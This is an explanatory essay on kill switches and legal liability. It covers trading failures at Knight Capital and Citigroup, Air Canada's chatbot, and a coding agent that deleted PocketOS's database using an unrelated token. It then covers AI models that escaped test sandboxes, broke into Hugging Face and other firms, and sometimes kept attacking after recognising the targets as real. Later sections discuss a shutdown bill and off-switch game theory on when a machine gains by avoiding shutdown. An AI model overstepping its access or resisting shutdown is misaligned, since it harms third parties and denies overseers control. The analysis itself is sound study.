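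American exchanges halt trading in a single stock if its price moves too sharply, and in the whole market if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC in 2012, said the single-stock halts had helped limit the damage from Knight's error, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). But they stopped trading in only a few of the affected stocks. Financial Advisor's *Knight market making unit had technical issue in early swings* reported at least six halted stocks, including one that had risen by more than 150%. The market-wide halt did not help because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, not driving down the entire index.

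*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires exchanges in the EU to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders if they are erroneous duplicates or if the member cannot cancel them itself. This provides a backup if a firm's own kill switch fails.

### Citigroup's partly working limits

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion of shares.

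The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes how the order got through. The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some concerned "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, but most concerned overridable "soft blocks". The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once, then clicked "OK" on a final message that gave the remaining value as about $196 billion.

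| What stopped part of the order | Value stopped |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion |
| Rejections because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after trading began | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation at 9:10 | Everything left except the $1.4 billion already sold |

The automatic controls stopped more than 90% of the order, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the order starting to trade, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

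Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup introduced the block in London 11 days after the error. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

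Human monitoring did even worse. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As prices fell, the desk phoned colleagues and checked the news to find out why. A second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

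The trader noticed the mistake after about 11 minutes and needed several attempts to cancel the sale. This worked only because the trading algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the whole day. Even so, it was selling about $1.7 million of shares a second.

The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, considerably more than the error had cost it. The fines reflected how Citigroup had managed its controls as well as one trader's typing error. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of large firms, had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. This was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority. Knight's fine was only a fraction of its loss, but a large fine would have taken more from shareholders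 who had already lost most of their investment.

### The risks of stopping

A trading kill switch stops the software but does not undo what it has already done, as with the cut-out switches on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. When SMARS finally stopped sending orders, Knight still had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and had to close them at whatever prices it could get. EU rules therefore require firms to plan how they will manage remaining orders and positions after a shutdown.

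Stopping trades can itself create a dangerous position. In May 2018 Citigroup's London broker tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same price to move a client's holding from another bank. An exchange limit rejected both orders as too large. Staff split the purchase in two and resent the first part, for 2 million shares, but did not notice the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The limit had worked as the exchange intended, but it applied to each order without regard to the other.

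A shutdown can also hurt other traders, who may suddenly find fewer people willing to buy or sell. During the "flash crash" of 2010, about $1 trillion of share value briefly disappeared, and many automated traders made the fall worse by withdrawing when prices began to swing. If many firms set similar limits, the same shock could trigger them all at once. Firms therefore have a good reason not to set limits so tight that ordinary volatility triggers them. For the same reason, Citigroup's decision to relax a limit in March 2020 is defensible, though leaving it relaxed for two years is much harder to defend.

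Knight had an overwhelming reason to stop the software, which was distorting prices instead of helping other people trade. Shutting down the whole company might have left a noticeable gap in the market, since Knight handled about a tenth of American share trading. Disconnecting SMARS alone would have removed much less of that trading, but staff could only do that safely if they knew which system was sending the orders.

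## AI agents that act beyond their instructions, 2024 to 2026

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

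In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

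The tribunal applied the rule on negligent misrepresentation, not strict liability, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless and that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. Carelessness was easy to find because the website gave contradictory information and Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The airline also relied on contract terms that it did not produce. A company that keeps test records and brings its contract to the hearing might do better. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

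Air Canada's chatbot could harm customers only by giving them wrong information. AI agents can also run commands and use accounts, so they can do damage directly, sometimes to people who have never dealt with the company that runs them.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it was doing a routine task in a test environment. When the agent ran into a login problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token from an unrelated file to do this.

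The deletion took nine seconds, so a supervisor would have had almost no chance to stop it. The backups were in the same volume and were deleted too. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered the data.

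When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can generate a plausible explanation that is inaccurate.

Knight Capital's trading software ran its code exactly as written, but no programmer had written the step that deleted PocketOS's database. People had still made several decisions that exposed the database. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent directly to its systems took effect at once. PocketOS had stored a token with full access to its account, and its latest separate backup was three months old. Crane says Railway never warned that a token created for managing web addresses could also delete data. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the token creation process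 did not make the choice obvious.

### What the contracts leave to the customer

PocketOS was a customer of both companies, so its contracts would largely decide what it could claim. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service* as of September 2026, customers who let the tool run code without review assume all the risks, expressly including data loss. Anysphere excludes liability for lost profits and caps all other liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months. A customer paying $200 a month could therefore recover at most $1,200, however large its losses.

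In June 2025, ten months before the deletion, Cursor added a clause making users bear the risks of the AI's suggestions, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), which covers its larger customers, makes the customer liable for all use of its access and responsible for its own backups. It also makes the customer liable for its authorised "agents", a word that lawyers wrote for human representatives. Whether the word includes software probably does not matter, because the customer is liable for all use of its access anyway.

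Courts often enforce such limits between businesses, though many refuse to protect a company from its own gross negligence or fraud. Crane's best argument may be that Anysphere's marketing, like Tesla's use of the name Autopilot, encouraged more trust than the product deserved. Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop actions that might alter or destroy live systems. But Anysphere could point to the warnings in its terms, and would ask why PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

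The rental firms had not agreed to any of these terms. They could sue Anysphere, Railway or Anthropic in negligence, but courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract with each other. Their more obvious claim is against PocketOS, which might then have to pay them without recovering much from its own suppliers. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but that was before Railway recovered the data, which greatly reduced the loss.

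Railway has since made every deletion reversible for 48 hours, however the command arrives. This pre-set limit protects customers even if an agent ignores its instructions. Crane draws the same lesson, arguing that rules in a prompt are only advisory and that the systems an agent can reach have to enforce them.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had reduced their usual safeguards. The environment was not supposed to give them internet access, but the models got out and searched for the test's answers.

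A longer account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that the trouble had begun two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet during a training run; an OpenAI team notices forbidden access around this time |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage in an internal system |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident |
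| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system; agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also used accounts at four other online services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

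The intrusion did not help the agents in the test. Most of them already had the answer the test required, but their written reasoning shows that they expected OpenAI to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

OpenAI staff could stop the tests, but they didn't begin doing so until eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. By then, Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion.

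### Similar intrusions by other companies' models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Irregular, a contractor, ran the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

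| Model | What it reached | What it did when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's login details and several hundred rows of its data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran its harmful software, including one at a security company whose systems it then entered | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | One company's web application | Stopped |

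Anthropic found all three cases by 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest intrusions dated from April, so at least one victim was not told for about three months.

Meta said on 5 August that its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service after a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Star also relays a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the victim's internal systems.

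Willison (2026) notes that Google had known of three cases since July but did not disclose them until a newspaper asked in September. Google said that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. That may be true, but the company whose model broke in is also the one judging whether anyone was harmed.

These delays matter legally because victims cannot sue over an intrusion they do not know about. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, but a victim may be unable to tell whose agent was responsible unless the company admits it. The victims depended on the companies for this information, just as California's regulators had depended on Cruise for the full video of its crash.

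### Hacking law requires a person with intent

Prosecutors would have had a strong case against a person who broke into Hugging Face in this way. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Before the larger intrusion, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", which would be powerful evidence of intent if it appeared in a human suspect's notes.

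An agent cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI had criminal intent. A company can be guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it in the course of their work. OpenAI's staff told the models to attack software, but only inside the test, and the company says no human directed what followed.

The employees who noticed forbidden internet access in late May knew that the barrier had failed at least once, but knowing about a risk is not enough for an offence under the Act. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only if someone intentionally accessed the computer. A prosecutor would need evidence that a person wanted the agents to enter outside systems, or learned that they were doing so and deliberately let them continue. OpenAI's account contains no such evidence.

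Anthropic's case has the same gap. In all four runs of the Opus 4.7 test that reached a real company, the model's reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model continued the attack. As far as Anthropic's account shows, no employee knew at the time that the system was real.

If prosecutors charge an AI company over an intrusion, the charge may well concern what its staff said afterwards. Cruise and Boeing both faced charges for deceiving regulators, and the intent in those cases was human. OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the risk of such charges by publishing detailed accounts, which also gave their victims evidence for a civil claim.

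### Whether OpenAI was negligent

Hugging Face would not need to prove intent in a negligence claim, only carelessness that caused a foreseeable harm.

OpenAI has two good points on foreseeability. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' earlier communications or understand their significance.

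The first point is weaker because the agents did not go straight from their first escape to Hugging Face. By July, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet without permission for weeks, and one of its teams had seen it happen. American courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, even if those employees don't tell their managers. OpenAI then resumed testing models on hacking tasks before it understood what had gone wrong. A break-in somewhere on the internet was a foreseeable kind of harm, so OpenAI did not have to foresee the exact route to Hugging Face.

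The test added to the risk. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. During the intrusion, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. A persistent agent is more likely to try something forbidden when its task may be impossible and it has no way to give up. It is less clear whether a reasonable developer would have known this in early July, since OpenAI drew the connection in its later investigation.

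OpenAI could fairly justify removing the model's refusals, since a model that refuses to hack cannot show how well it hacks. But that does not explain why nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agents once they got out. Uber had a comparable excuse for switching off Volvo's automatic braking, and it made the same mistake of removing one protection without adding another.

Anthropic argues that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. That distinction may help its reputation, but an operational failure is probably easier to prove in court, because a jury can understand that someone left an internet connection open without learning how a model reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later said the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security", which a claimant's lawyer could quote.

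### The other possible defendants

OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, and no operator supervised them step by step. A court might still have to consider several other parties.

| Party | Possible argument against it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's engineers | They set up or supervised the tests carelessly | They followed the company's plans and could not pay for a large loss |
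| JFrog, which makes the flawed software | Its product let the agents out | It made a tool for distributing software, and OpenAI chose to rely on it as part of the barrier |
| Hugging Face | It had security flaws of its own | Those flaws were previously unknown |
| Hugging Face's users | Some had exposed their login details online | Their carelessness does not excuse someone else's break-in |

OpenAI could be vicariously liable for a careless engineer, but not for the agents themselves. This distinction matters less if OpenAI was careless as an organisation, because Hugging Face could then sue it directly without naming an engineer. In the Tempe case, Uber would normally have been liable for Rafaela Vasquez's inattention. But if every OpenAI engineer had acted reasonably and the company's procedures were sound, there would be no wrong for which OpenAI could be held liable.

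Anthropic and Meta could each blame Irregular for leaving the connection open. A court might agree in part and divide the fault. In a state with several-only liability, the victim would bear Irregular's share if the contractor could not pay. But Anthropic and Meta chose to run the tests and could have checked the connection first. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks and live monitoring by either company might have exposed the problem sooner.

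### The losses Hugging Face could recover

Even a convincing negligence claim could fail because of the type of loss. Suppose Hugging Face had spent $2 million on investigators and repairs, and lost another $5 million because nervous customers left. Nobody was hurt and no equipment broke, so most of the loss would be purely financial. Many American courts refuse to award damages for such losses in negligence cases between strangers, though the rule and its exceptions vary by state. Hugging Face would have to argue that the agents had damaged its property, or that an exception applied.

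The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue and prosecutors bring charges. It covers the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring systems if the loss is at least $5,000 in a year. Most or all of the $2 million would therefore count. The $5 million probably would not, because the Act covers lost revenue only when an interruption of service causes it.

To recover its costs under the Act, a victim must first prove a violation, which requires proof of intent. The Act also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face could bring a separate negligence claim without proving intent, but such claims often exclude the kind of costs it incurred, so it might be unable to recover them either way.

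People suing over private data the agents copied would have to identify a real injury, such as fraud, and connect it to this intrusion. OpenAI describes the private data taken from Hugging Face as limited, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone sold it.

Hugging Face also has commercial reasons not to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the first disclosure, and OpenAI gave the company access to its models for defensive work. Small firms such as the victims in Anthropic's tests have less to gain from such a partnership, but they have less money for a lawsuit that might establish little.

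### The UK's legal statement

English law has taken a clear position on some of these questions, at least in theory. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce legal statement on AI harms* (2026). This was four days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately.

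The statement is not binding, but Whittaker says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts and lawyers have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker calls the new statement "authoritative", but belonged to the expert group behind it and so is not quite independent. Judges who have no AI precedents to follow may well find it useful all the same.

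The taskforce's general view is that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most AI harms. Several of its conclusions would matter in a case like Hugging Face's:

- A developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger", as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports. Running models that can hack, with reduced safeguards and a barrier that has already failed, seems a good candidate.
- An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI tool, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).
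- Some duties cannot be delegated. A hospital that owes its patients such a duty would remain responsible for their care if it handed part of the work to software.
- A victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages but never eliminate them. Pinsent Masons quotes the example of a user who fails to intervene "when errors first emerged".

The last point applies more to a customer like PocketOS than to Hugging Face. If PocketOS's contract allowed it to recover any damages, an English court might reduce them because it kept a powerful token in an ordinary file. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents, so it had no instructions to follow or output to supervise.

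The statement also covers cases like Moffatt's. A company could be liable for a chatbot's negligent misstatement if the chatbot makes it on the company's behalf or the company adopts it. A&O Shearman finds some of the other conclusions surprising, including that sending software updates might help to show that a developer has taken on a duty of care, and that a professional might sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI.

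The statement's positive assessment of existing law is only partly reassuring for a business harmed by a stranger's agent. English courts also restrict claims for purely financial loss.

### Can an agent do harm for which nobody is liable?

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes the opposing view that agents are not independent actors and that companies answer for what the agents do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to hold creators liable for what they build.

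Weil's argument does not require an agent to be a legal person, and neither the Canadian tribunal nor the UK taskforce treats one as such. The two sides disagree about what this means for the company's liability. If an agent's act counts as the company's own, the company is responsible for it, much as Air Canada was for its website. If the agent is a tool, the company is responsible only for using it carelessly, and a careful company may owe nothing.

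Ferguson's position is a convincing reply to any company that tries to blame its software. It also indicates how the FTC might use its power against unfair or deceptive business practices, for example if a company advertised safeguards that did not work. But it does not bind the courts, and each element that a particular law requires must still be proved. Saying that OpenAI is responsible for its agents does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face, or that a court will award damages for purely financial losses.

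Weil's warning therefore seems right about criminal law. Calling the agents "rogue" overstates the liability gap in civil law, because the known intrusions followed human mistakes that a victim could describe to a jury, such as an open connection or a warning that did not reach the right people. The gap would be much wider if a developer had tested its barrier thoroughly, monitored its agents and seen no sign of trouble before they escaped. As companies fix the obvious mistakes, such cases may account for more of the remaining harm.

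### What the authorities have done

In the United States, the first official responses to the intrusions were mostly demands for explanations. On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and asked how the company contained its models and who had authorised the reduced safeguards.

The White House became more forceful in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stanciuc reports. The warning imposed no penalty. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules, since a lawsuit is little use to a victim who does not know about the intrusion.

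Lawsuits are already testing existing law, according to Stanciuc, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would change who pays for harm. The Hugging Face breach also prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would create a power to shut down AI models.

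## The AI Kill Switch Act: a proposed power to shut down AI models

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use it. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

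The government has already taken a model offline without such a law, though partly by accident. In June 2026, after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department relented later that month (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu (2026) argues in *AI is already too powerful* that officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

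### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed using more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A firm that builds its product on someone else's model can also qualify. The department, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

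By the same deadline, the agency would have to write rules requiring each company to be able to:

1. stop the model from running ("inference")
2. end users' access to it
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
4. shut the model down.

The agency must also consider requiring milder measures when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might have to slow the model, cut its computing power, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu describes the response as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when milder measures would not be enough. However, the bill only requires the agency to consider those measures.

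A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the model of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
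- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a shutdown need not be permanent. The company must also warn users where practicable.

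| Stage of an appeal | Deadline | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | It stays in force |
| The Secretary decides | 5 days after the request | Silence counts as a refusal |
| The company goes to the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order | The bill does not say |

A company could pay up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The higher penalty would be ruinous for a company that barely meets the revenue test, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned $20 billion a year from a model, or about $55 million a day, might lose less by defying the order than by obeying it. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably worry such a company more than the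 penalty.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach would count

In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the June export controls, but the text gives that claim little support.

The main difficulty is that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents got out during an internal test. The department could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. That is the more sensible reading, because otherwise the worst failures of a test would be exempt. But OpenAI could respond that it was doing "other structured testing", which the bill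 does not define.

The department would also have to classify the breach as one of the four kinds of incident. Loss of control is the obvious choice, since nobody died and nobody has reported $100 million of damage. That classification is debatable, however, because OpenAI wanted its agents to solve the test, and the model used a forbidden method to do so. Lieu himself writes that it "was just trying to finish its homework". The bill's examples would help the department, since they include a model that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context".

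The revenue test could also exempt new models if the department applied it to each model separately. One of the models in the breach was unreleased, so OpenAI had earned nothing from it. Even a model released in January 2026 would be exempt for the rest of that year, because it had no revenue in 2025. The agency could fix this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and technology. The bill gives it no similar power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exclusion.

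Even if the breach had counted, an order would have come too late. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 16 days after it began stopping the tests. The four required capabilities would not have helped either, because OpenAI could already stop its agents and none of the four involves detecting a problem.

The June episode fits the text even less well. Researchers had shown that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. Without an incident to cite, officials would probably have had to rely on export law again.

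The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion, so the breach probably influenced the bill's timing and publicity more than its wording. Congress could improve the bill by exempting only what stays inside the controlled environment and by allowing mild orders when there is a "credible risk", a phrase the bill already uses for the companies' own graduated measures. The second change would also make the power easier to abuse.

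### What a switch is worth

Suppose a company is considering a system with a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 10 and a 40% chance of causing a harm of 20. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the expected harm is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The value of running the system therefore depends on how much of the expected harm the company can avoid.

| How the company can stop the system | Calculation | Value |
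|---|---|---|
| It cannot | 6 − 8 | −2 |
| A switch that works one time in five | 6 − 6.4 | −0.4 |
| A switch that works half the time | 6 − 4 | +2 |
| A switch that always works, but only after half the harm | 6 − 4 | +2 |
| A perfect switch | 6 − 0 | +6 |

A company that leaves the system off gets 0, so the system is worth running only if the switch works more than a quarter of the time. A good switch can therefore make a system worth running when it otherwise wouldn't be. This supports the argument, which the bill's backers often make, that cars can go fast because they have brakes.

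By the same arithmetic, a switch can do harm. If the company believes its switch is perfect when it works one time in five, it will run a system it should have left off. Ben Green's objection to human oversight, that it makes faulty systems acceptable, also applies to kill switches. A switch used only after an incident "has occurred" loses much of its value if most of the harm comes at the start.

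### When a machine has reason to accept being switched off

These figures assume that the system does nothing to stop people from using the switch. That assumption was safe for Knight Capital's trading software but is less safe for AI agents. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes that some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in tests while trying to finish a task.

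A machine does not need a survival instinct to behave like this. Almost any goal is harder to achieve when switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would nevertheless have reason to leave its switch alone. In their game a robot wants whatever is good for a particular human, but is unsure whether the action it is considering would be good for her. It has three options:

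- act at once, bypassing the human
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

With the numbers above, acting at once is worth −2 on average. Waiting is worth +6, because a human who always decides correctly will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. The robot therefore gains 6 by waiting rather than switching itself off, its next best option.

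In general, the gain from waiting for such a human is the smaller of the expected benefit if the action is good (here 6) and the expected harm if it is bad (here 8). Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it assigns some probability to both outcomes. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, because the human switches it off only if the action would be a mistake.

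Human error weakens this result. The table below adds a human who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Value of waiting for a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The unsure robot still waits. The robot that is 90% confident does slightly better by bypassing the human, because her mistakes would do more harm than her corrections would prevent. A completely certain robot has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where people err less often when more is at stake.

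Bypassing the human is sometimes the right choice. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related finding, by Milli and colleagues, that a machine with a good understanding of what people want can serve them better by not always obeying. But people most need the switch when a robot is confident and wrong. Designers could make robots less certain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too many doubts would defer so often that it would be of little use.

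The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid shutdown, because it may have seen evidence that the human has not and expect her to stop something useful. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange limited information can make the robot defer less.

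The game's most basic assumption is that the robot is trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting a robot to do so as a difficult open problem. A robot with some other goal has no reason to take her approval into account. The game can therefore guide the design of machines that accept shutdown, but it gives little assurance about the models that companies sell today. For now, it is safer to put the switch outside the model's control, for example by relying on the company's control of the servers. The bill's four capabilities are compatible with that approach, but they would fail if a model had copied itself to servers elsewhere.

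### Objections to a shutdown power

**Nobody can recall a downloaded model.** Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and an order to the developer will not stop it. The bill partly avoids this problem by covering companies that provide a model through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only publishes weights might fall outside it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) ties the bill's urgency to "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights stay with their developers. That focus is partly justified, since the known intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models involved systems that the companies could still switch off. But the law would become less useful as downloadable models became more capable, and it could give developers a reason to publish weights to escape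 it.

**Other services may fail when a model stops.** TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages from patients could not wait a week for an appeal. The bill requires the agency to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and reverting to an earlier version of the model would often be enough. But the order itself only has to be "proportionate" to the incident, and the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm to users, which would be a sensible addition. Deployers such as hospitals also have some responsibility to keep a backup, because a model can fail without any order.

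**A government could abuse the power.** *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that officials could shut down AI "on a whim". This is an exaggeration, because the Secretary must find that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, report to Congress and face review in court. But the bill defines loss of control very broadly. It sets no minimum level of harm, and a coding assistant that reorganises files nobody asked it to touch is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. An administration that disliked a large developer could probably find such an incident there. A court might well rule the shutdown disproportionate, but perhaps only after the model had been offline for days. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. Making them expire quickly unless a judge extends them would reduce the risk of abuse without slowing the first response.

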